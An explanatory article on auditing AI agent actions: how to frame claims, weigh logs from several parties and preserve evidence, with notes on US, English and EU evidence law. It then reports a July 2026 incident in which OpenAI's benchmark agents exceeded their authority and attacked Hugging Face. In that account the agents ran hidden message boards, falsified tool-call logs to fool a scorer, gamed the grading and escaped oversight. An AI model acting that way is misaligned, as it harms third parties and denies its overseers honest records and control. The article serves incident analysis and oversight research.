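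Sello leaves part of each receipt unencrypted, and that part identifies the service's signing key and contains the hash of the agent's token. Anyone reading the public log could therefore see which services handled calls under the same token, though not what the calls contained. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) also warns that receipts can contain identifiers that link records, and calls for access controls and limits on how long operators keep receipts.

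Deleting records quickly protects people's data but can destroy evidence. If the payment service deletes network addresses after 30 days and the owner compares the records once a quarter, the address behind the sixteenth payment may be gone before anyone notices the payment. If the shop compared the two sets of payments every day, it could keep most details only briefly and preserve the full records for the few payments that don't match.

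## Reaching a finding that stands up to challenge

The shop owner has 15 payments that break the grant, a new grant that reached the server's log after the payments, and a sixteenth payment with no known sender. The software company that runs the agent will probably dispute whatever the owner concludes. Zhao's method prepares for this by defining what would count as proof before anyone reads the records, because someone who has already read them can choose a test that gives the answer they want.

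### Fixing the claim before reading the records

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable once somebody has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the decision rule. The investigator must also be able to obtain the records. The approach comes from assurance engagements, in which an accountant checks a company's statement against agreed criteria. Before accepting the work, the accountant asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence can be obtained.

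The firm in Zhao's example states that "a person approves every external email", which specifies none of the four. The table shows Zhao's auditable version next to one for the shop.

| Element | The firm's emails | The shop's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Version 3 of the email policy: a signed-in person approves a grant naming the recipient and attachment before the email goes out | The owner's delegation; a later grant counts only if a record outside the company's control shows that the owner approved it before the payment |
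| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March | Payments that the agent made from the shop's account on 12 March |
| Records and writers | Agent's log (the agent), grant log (authorization server), delivery log (mail gateway) | Agent's log (the harness), grant log (the company's server), ledger (payment service), model requests (model provider), statement (bank) |
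| Decision rule | The three verdicts below | The same |

The rewritten claim about emails is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, allows one approval to cover a batch of documents, and applies to only one version of the policy. A customer who relied on the original statement may have expected more than the firm can show.

Zhao advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before examining any records. The shop's owner has already seen the log, so the shop's rule can't be an unbiased test of the 15 payments. The owner can still send the rule to the company before requesting the remaining records, so that neither side can adjust it to fit what the bank or the model provider returns.

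### Three verdicts

For a claim that every action complied with a policy, Zhao's rule allows three verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one action violated the policy.
- Supported: the records demonstrably cover every action, and each action complied.
- Undecidable: the records establish neither, and the investigator names the record that is missing.

If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.

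### Why a violation is easier to prove than compliance

The proof uses the same comparison of possible histories as Zhao's argument about approvals. The correct verdict depends on every history that fits the available records, including events that nobody recorded:

> supported ⇔ the claim is true in every history that fits the records
>
> contradicted ⇔ the claim is false in every history that fits the records
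>
> undecidable ⇔ it is true in some and false in others

Suppose the only record is the agent's own log, which lists 300 payments, all within a grant. The agent may have made only those payments, or it may also have made a $5,000 payment outside the grant that the harness never logged. The log would be identical in both cases, so whether every payment complied has to be undecidable.

The same holds for any log that only the agent's side writes, even if it is signed and anchored.

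Disproving the claim that an agent took only authorized actions takes much less evidence than proving it. If the payment service's ledger establishes that the agent made a $5,000 payment, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, the claim is false regardless of what else the agent did. The investigator can therefore reach this verdict even if many other records are missing.

An outside record is necessary for the verdict "supported", but it may not be enough. The payment service's ledger would support a claim about all the agent's payments only if the agent had no other way to pay.

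### Two emails from one account

An email from Zhao's invented firm shows how the rule works. A user confirmed it in the chat window without a grant, and it went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log and the gateway's record both contain the email, with matching attachment hashes. If the server's log is complete, this email violates the policy and contradicts the firm's claim about the whole of March, regardless of how many other emails complied.

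The other is the unexplained fourth email, which has no grant and is missing from the agent's log. The gateway identifies only the account, which the agent shares with people at the firm, so the verdict is undecidable. The agent's log is signed and its hash chain is valid, but it has no outside anchor, so the firm could also have removed an entry.

Even if the email to the press address had never existed, the auditor could not support the claim about March without first matching every delivery in the gateway's record with a grant.

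### The assumption that nobody invents an action

Both emails came from the same shared account, and neither had a grant. Their verdicts differ because the agent's log has an entry for only one of them. Zhao's model assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of the log but never record one the agent didn't take.

The assumption is hard to defend in general, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness log things that never happened. Without it, a person could have sent the email to the press address and then added an entry to the agent's log to blame the agent. The gateway's record would look the same either way, so the email would be undecidable too, until a client identifier or another outside record showed who had sent it.

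It is somewhat reasonable to assume that a log entry is true when it harms whoever wrote it, since a company rarely gains by inventing a violation by its own agent. But an individual employee who had stolen $75,000 would have a good reason to create 15 log entries in the agent's name. An investigator should therefore look for outside records of both what happened and who did it.

Zhao's model also assumes that independent systems record events accurately and that an approval under a signed-in account came from the account holder. Both are reasonable starting points, but a ledger can contain a duplicate line, and someone else may have used the account holder's unlocked phone.

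The email case is a teaching example, and Zhao did not test how well auditors do with the method. To test this, researchers would start with complete records containing known violations, delete fields or whole logs, and count the auditors' correct verdicts and false accusations.

### Ruling out other explanations

Anyone who disputes a finding will offer another explanation for the same records. A record rules out that explanation only if it would look different had the explanation been true. The table lists eight common alternative explanations.

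| Explanation | What it would change | Record that could exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account | Who acted | Client identifier at the payment service, or the model provider's copy of the request |
| Stolen key | Who signed an entry or used a token | Network addresses and key-use records, or certified times from before the theft |
| Lost grant log | Whether a grant existed | A backup covering the whole period in which somebody could have approved one |
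| Late write | Whether approval came before the action | The token hash that the payment service stored with the payment |
| Clock error | The order of events | Synchronisation logs, or an exchange that both systems recorded |
| Reassigned task | Which delegation applied | The assignment history and the complete list of grants for all agents |
| Harness fault | Whether a logged call took place | The payment service's ledger, including refused requests |
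| Planted instructions | Why the agent acted | Copies of everything the agent had read before the call |

A reassigned task is easy to overlook. Suppose the owner had moved large payments to a second agent on 11 March, under a new grant, but the harness kept logging them under the first agent's name. Comparing those payments with the first agent's grant would falsely indicate a violation.

Unlike the other explanations, planted instructions don't make the payments any more authorized. An investigator who can't rule them out can still report that the agent exceeded its delegated authority and that the cause is undetermined.

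When a log is lost, Zhao recommends reporting the loss as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict on the action. Otherwise an operator could avoid criticism by losing an incriminating log. The report should also list any explanation that the records don't rule out, so that no one can later claim the report missed it.

### Breach, intent, fault and liability

A contradicted claim means an action broke a stated policy. Zhao's verdict on the email to the press address does not establish what the user who confirmed the email intended or who is legally responsible.

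The shop's 15 payments could receive the same verdict even if their causes were different. If the card processor failed and the harness retried by another route, using a recipient that a developer had left in a settings file, nobody intended the payments, though the company may still be at fault for the settings. If an attacker hid instructions in an invoice, the attacker intended the payments, and whether the company is also at fault depends partly on which precautions it had promised to take.

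Liability also depends on rules that have little to do with the logs. Under the law of agency, an unauthorized act can bind the principal if the principal's own conduct gave the other party good reason to believe the agent had authority. The agent's owner might therefore have to bear a loss from an action the owner never authorized.

If a principal approves an act afterwards, knowing the material facts, the law generally treats the act as if it had been authorized. If the owner had knowingly approved the payments at 14:12, that late approval could affect who bears the loss, even though the payments were outside the delegation when the agent made them. Like the rest of agency law, this rule applies to an AI agent only by analogy.

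### Preserving the records

An opponent who can't explain a record away may argue that somebody changed it during the investigation. To prevent this, the investigator should take these steps as early as possible:

1. Withdraw the agent's access to payments, stop automatic deletion, and ask the bank, the payment service and the model provider to preserve their records.
2. Copy the log files in their stored form before anyone restarts, updates or migrates the harness. Screenshots and spreadsheets usually lose fields that the investigator needs to recompute the hashes.
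3. Compute a hash of every copied file immediately. Note the time, the source, the software used and the person who made the copy, then send the hashes to somebody outside the dispute.
4. Lock the first copy against changes and work only on a second one.
5. Keep a custody log that shows who received the files, when and for what purpose, and recompute the hashes at each handover.

A hash taken on the day of collection shows only that the copy hasn't changed since then. If the owner collects the agent's log on 20 March, the accountant's anchor can reveal changes made to the entries between 14:10 on 12 March and collection, and the collection hash can reveal later changes to the copy. Neither can reveal changes made in the minutes before the anchor.

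To repeat the checks years later, the investigator also needs the public keys, their revocation dates, any secret keys required to verify or decrypt old entries, and the exact version of the program that put entries into canonical form. Brömme recommends fixed rules for character encoding, timestamps, redactions and attachments.

The same archive should hold the versions of the harness, the model, the tool descriptions and the gateway's rules. These may not be enough to reproduce the agent's behaviour, because a provider can retire a model, and even the same version may produce a different reply to the same request. Copies of the original requests and replies are therefore more useful than the ability to rerun the agent.

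Brömme also suggests hashing and anchoring the reports that verification programs produce. If the owner's expert found a valid chain on 21 March, an anchored report would make that result difficult to replace later, but it would not show that the entries were true.

### How US federal courts treat agent logs

A party who offers a log in a US federal court has to show that it is genuine, and may also have to deal with the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside court when a party offers them as true. These are the most relevant parts of the Federal Rules of Evidence:

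| Rule | What it requires | Use in the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| 803(6), an exception to hearsay for business records | A person with knowledge made or supplied the record at about the time of the event, and the business kept such records routinely; the opponent can still show that it is untrustworthy | Supplier lists and notes that staff entered |
| 901(a) | Enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims | Any record |
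| 901(b)(9) | A description of a system and evidence that it produces accurate results | The agent's log or the payment ledger |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's certificate about such a system, in place of a witness | The same records |
| 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that a copy of electronic data is genuine, usually based on matching hashes | The files from the collection |

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output. The remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. By the same reasoning, a log entry that the harness wrote automatically probably isn't hearsay, while a bookkeeper's comment in the same file may be. A spreadsheet the owner prepared for the lawsuit probably wouldn't qualify as a routine business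 record.

Showing that a log is genuine is fairly easy because Rule 901(a) sets a low standard. However, the committee stresses that a certificate under Rule 902(13) establishes only authenticity, and an opponent can still argue that the information is unreliable. Similarly, a certificate under Rule 902(14) could correctly confirm that a copy is exact even if the original log was false from the start.

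Rule 901(b)(9) blurs this distinction because it covers authenticity but refers to accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes that criticism. It also describes a warning in an October 2025 memo for the committee that abolishing the rule could have unintended effects on simple machine-generated evidence, such as a payment timestamp.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

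Expert testimony must meet a higher standard under Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods. Proposed Rule 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would have extended this standard to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert.

Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule, but it discussed a new draft that refers to "artificial intelligence" instead, normally requires an expert, and requires the party to give advance notice. In June, the committee above it also declined to act and sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

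The advisory committee heard from outside experts on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. In early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already said in May that the earliest possible start was more than three years away. For now, courts must use the existing rules.

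The proposal would matter more for deviation scores than for log entries, because a program's conclusion that a $5,000 payment was suspicious resembles an opinion, while an entry that lists the payment is not one. If an expert relies on that conclusion in court, Rule 702 already applies. The grant and the ledger are stronger evidence for the owner, because a judge can compare the two without trusting a detector.

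The committee is also keeping a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes, or convincing fakes made with generative AI. The draft's definition includes text, so it could cover a log that a language model invented. A party who called the log a fake would first need evidence of fabrication, such as an anchor that doesn't match. The other side would then have to show that the log was more likely genuine than not. Baker Botts notes that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges reported dealing with a deepfake challenge, which may explain why the committee isn't treating the rule as urgent.

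### The English presumption after Horizon

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes how this came about. A 1984 law required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing that requirement, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

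The Post Office scandal showed the risk. Its accounting software, Horizon, produced false figures, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The presumption that software worked correctly is rebuttable, so once a defendant shows that it may not have, the side relying on it has to prove that it did. But as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, a defendant is unlikely to find such evidence without access to the system. The shop's owner would have the same difficulty with the software company's server.

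Even when the computer did work properly, the presumption doesn't establish that an agent's log is complete. A harness can run exactly as its developer wrote it and still leave tool calls out of the log, as SWE-agent's did.

The government asked for views on reform in early 2025. It wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, such as accounting figures, and to exclude material that a device records, such as emails and photographs. An agent's log could fit either category, because a harness records the model's messages but also generates its own entries about what happened. The log would probably count as software-generated, but a new law would need to make that explicit.

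Reform has since moved slowly. The law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on a February amendment that would have set admissibility requirements for computer evidence in criminal cases (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). In March, Lord Beamish complained in the House of Lords that the presumption of reliability remained in place, and asked the government to address civil cases as well (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In September, the government was still promising on its page a summary of the 2025 responses "in due course", and the presumption appears to remain in force.

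### What EU law will require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Zhao gives the dates from which this duty applies, after a regulation of July 2026 postponed it:

| High-risk system | Logging duty applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

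The same dates apply to Article 14, on human oversight. It requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A log of repeated approvals is not evidence that they can do either.

An agent that only pays a shop's suppliers probably isn't high-risk, so its owner can't count on these duties. Even where they apply, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or require a second writer. Two technical standards on logging were still awaiting approval in September 2026. The Act requires operators to keep logs for at least six months in many cases, which may be too short if a dispute starts late.

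Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, as Brömme notes. A provider that begins collecting evidence only after a complaint would have little time to compare several logs.

### The verdict on the shop's payments

Suppose the owner's requests produce these results. The bank statement shows 16 transfers of $5,000. The model provider returns 15 payment requests that match the agent's log, but can't confirm that it kept every request. The payment service has deleted its sign-in data. The software company offers only entry 884 from its own server to support the late grant.

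| Proposition | The 15 logged payments | The sixteenth payment |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Established by the ledger and the bank | Established by the ledger and the bank |
| Attribution | The agent, according to the provider's copies and the matching identifiers | Unknown |
| Authority | Outside the delegation | A breach only if the agent made the payment |
| Integrity of the agent's log | Entries unchanged since the 14:10 anchor | No entry to check |
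| Completeness of the agent's log | Not established | A gap only if the payment went through the harness |

The claim that every payment by the agent on 12 March was within the delegation is therefore contradicted. One payment outside the delegation would have been enough to contradict it, but the owner needs all 15 to account for the $75,000.

The late grant doesn't change the result unless the company can show that its server was late in recording a genuine approval. Ideally, the company would show this with an access token that matches the hash stored by the payment service.

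This puts the burden of proof on the company, which could object. If nobody had fixed a rule about late grants, Zhao's method might return "undecidable", because a delayed entry means the grant log may have been incomplete when the agent paid. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant entry. Here it seems fair that the company should, since it runs the server, would have issued any token and could have anchored each grant immediately. The case for this would be weaker if the payment service had deleted the token hash before the company could ask for it.

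The rule also doesn't justify calling the grant a forgery. The available records can't distinguish a backdated entry from a slow queue, so the finding should cover only what they establish:

> On 12 March, the shop's agent made 15 payments of $5,000 to a recipient not covered by the owner's delegation. No record outside the software company's control shows that the owner had approved them. The cause is not known. A sixteenth payment of $5,000 left the same account, and the available records do not identify the sender.

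A matching token would be a reason to reconsider the verdict on the 15 payments. For the sixteenth payment, the owner would need a record that identifies the sender, such as a client identifier from a backup at the payment service.

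## How records tied OpenAI's agents to the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could tell from its own records what had happened but not who was responsible. OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving but didn't know they had attacked another company. The two companies found the connection on 20 July by comparing their separate records.

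The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Their instructions allowed each agent to attack only an assigned program, using one specified flaw, and nobody disputes that they exceeded that authority. It was harder to establish who had done what and how much of it the records had captured.

### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's August 2026 incident report describes warning signs from two months before the intrusion. OpenAI had meant agents in separate runs to work alone, but from 12 May they left each other messages in Artifactory, the internal store that supplied their software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using this message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

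On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search for open network services. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Responders had identified the message board in June, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or understand its significance. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had set up a new message board by the following day.

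### Hugging Face's disclosure

Hugging Face detected the intrusion separately. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security telemetry, and several signals together revealed the compromise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but stated that the underlying model was unknown. The company gave no false-alarm rate for its detector, so this one success is not evidence that the method works reliably.

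On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about unusual calls related to identities and permissions in Artifactory. The calls came from agents acting inside OpenAI's infrastructure, six days after Hugging Face had shut the intruders out. At first, nothing connected the alert to Hugging Face. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37.

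### The three matches

While investigating the alert, OpenAI found that agents had been storing files in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among these files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It also reported that its own investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

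*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same account of how OpenAI learned of its role. It isn't independent confirmation, because it relies on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

Each match could have had another explanation:

| Match | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Two replaced credentials | Hugging Face was also replacing credentials as a precaution, or another intruder had stolen the same ones |
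| OpenAI's server name | OpenAI was a customer, or an intruder had planted the name |
| Organization 1 account | Its login details had leaked publicly, so other people could have used it |

The three matches are also not fully independent. The Organization 1 account held credentials and files relating to both companies, and some of its contents were public. An outsider who found the public contents could in principle have produced all three matches. OpenAI was therefore right to conclude on 20 July only that the two incidents were "likely" related. The agents' transcripts, which record their reasoning and tool calls, later provided much more direct evidence.

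Even so, the matches were better evidence than either company's log alone. Hugging Face had replaced the two credentials before OpenAI asked about them, so it couldn't have chosen them to fit OpenAI's findings. Each company's records also filled a gap in the other's, because Hugging Face could establish what had happened on its servers and OpenAI could connect the stored files to its own agents.

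The public details of this comparison come mainly from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent evidence against itself, and Hugging Face also attributed the intrusion to OpenAI's evaluation in its later timeline.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published its timeline on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The summary describes about 17,600 recovered actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

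Most of the detail came from the agents' logs on an outside machine they had used as a base, which a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while stopping the intrusion. Its analysts matched the entries to commands and evaluation submissions, then compared them with Hugging Face's own records from its data-processing machines and API.

The analysts had first tried commercial language models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. With the model's help, they deciphered most of the material the agents had encrypted.

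The comparison with Hugging Face's own records is the most important check on the count, because the agents controlled the outside machine and could have altered its logs. If a command in those logs matches a request in Hugging Face's records, the command almost certainly reached Hugging Face. The summary doesn't give the share of actions that matched, so the outside machine's logs may be the only evidence for some of them.

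noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The daily figures add up to 17,613, which agrees with the rounded total. This confirms only the arithmetic, since both figures come from the same reconstruction. The table also shows that more than a quarter of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's production systems early on 11 July, so the total isn't a count of break-ins.

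The total is also a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs and OpenAI says the agents sent requests through other web services too. The two companies' timelines differ in places. The first action Hugging Face recovered came about six hours before the time OpenAI gives for the agents' first successful command on the outside machine. Earlier failed attempts might explain the gap.

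Outsiders had some evidence that didn't depend on either company's internal logs. The security company HiddenLayer based its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* on more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

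The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The agreement limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the earlier training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The researchers also didn't check OpenAI's incident report, which they hadn't seen before publication. Their work is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it isn't an audit of OpenAI's response.

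OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant agent activity, a gap that an investigator could not have seen from the individual transcripts. For the final visit, OpenAI instead searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the message board's location, and found 1,196.

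### Telling the agents apart

The agents posted under names they had made up, such as JAN183411. Anyone on the board could use any name, and one agent accidentally posted as another. At least 19 agents eventually published keys for digital signatures, but they signed only 429 messages.

To identify which agent wrote each message, Wijk and colleagues looked for the tool call that created it. They tested this on 100 randomly chosen messages, excluding files. They found the exact call in a transcript for 93 messages, only the probable author for six, and neither for one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, though the sample alone is also compatible with a share slightly below 95%.

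The method is stronger than relying on names because it compares the message on the board with the record of the action that created it. But OpenAI supplied both records, so they are less independent than records from two companies would be.

Most transcripts included times only for the beginning and end of a run. To date the actions in between, the researchers looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example after running a date command, and estimated the rest from those points. They checked the method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 tool calls.

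They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The second figure is less certain because it depends on a language model's classification of the transcripts.

### Altered and missing transcripts

At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified. In one, the logged command should have printed "REAL", but the output reads "SPOOFTEST" because a different, hidden command had run. A hash chain would not have exposed this entry.

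All the falsified calls Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, apparently meant to deceive an automated scorer. But their search missed some cases, and more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI was referring to other runs or a different set of logs. The outside researchers did not resolve the discrepancy.

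An agent's transcript could also lose recent activity when its working environment restarted, and some transcripts ended early. The researchers estimated that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The researchers found failed attempts to delete messages but couldn't rule out successful ones.

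The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made several errors, including understating how deceptively one agent had behaved. The researchers checked selected passages themselves but acknowledge that they might not have noticed if the model had deliberately misled them. Hugging Face used another developer's model for its analysis, which avoids this conflict of interest, but the analysis could still contain mistakes.

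### What later accounts corrected

Some details of the early reports turned out to be wrong or incomplete:

| Early account | Later finding |
|---|---|
| An unknown model, perhaps a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one | An unreleased OpenAI research model ran about 95% of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5% |
| A single agent | About 700 agents took part in the attack |
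| One weekend | Two and a half days inside Hugging Face, and four and a half including preparation |
| Tens of thousands of actions | About 17,600 recovered actions, with an unknown number missing |

Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned many short-lived sandboxes, but breached.company acknowledges that most outlets, including itself, reported a single agent acting over one weekend. The two-and-a-half-day figure comes from the opening of Hugging Face's timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Both durations can be correct because they measure different things.

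The larger figure, tens of thousands of actions, may also be correct, because the later reconstruction establishes only a minimum. Hugging Face's disclosure gave that figure alongside a count of more than 17,000 recorded events. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the larger figure on 20 July, before OpenAI had disclosed its role.

A network address or account name in the records could also have led an investigator to blame someone who hadn't carried out the attack. The agents had worked from a machine rented by Modal's customer and stored files in an account belonging to a user of Organization 1. Modal confirmed that its platform hadn't been compromised, and OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of the account.

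The agents' motive is less settled, but the attribution of the intrusion to OpenAI's agents doesn't depend on it. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Their explanation is probably better supported, although it depends partly on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol.

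### Would OpenAI's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the activity. It makes a similar claim about a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, which it extended to more of its research after the incident. The evidence differs for each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Evidence from OpenAI | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for dangerous cyber tasks | In tests, it would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym responses | Whether it can separate forbidden attacks from the exploits that the benchmark asks for |
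| Second model that reviews risky tool calls | In preliminary tests on transcripts from the incident, it would have flagged most dangerous actions | The number of transcripts and the false-alarm rate |
| Monitor that reads the model's reasoning | OpenAI states that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | How OpenAI tested this, and how often the monitor would have flagged ordinary runs |

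OpenAI made these claims after it knew which behaviour to look for, and its report acknowledges that hindsight helped it find such behaviour in old transcripts. The product safeguards also weren't active during the evaluations, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

The claim about the reasoning monitor is still plausible, because in the reasoning it would have read, the agents wrote openly about cheating and about attacks they knew were outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had disguised this reasoning to fool the scorer.

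The number of false alarms also matters because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. A fair test would fix the monitor's version and threshold, then apply it to every run from June and July, including the ordinary ones. Someone outside OpenAI should count the alerts, since the METR and Redwood investigation didn't cover safeguards.

An earlier alert might not have stopped the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert, correctly traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue. Under the new procedure, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule could have helped more in June than a better detector.
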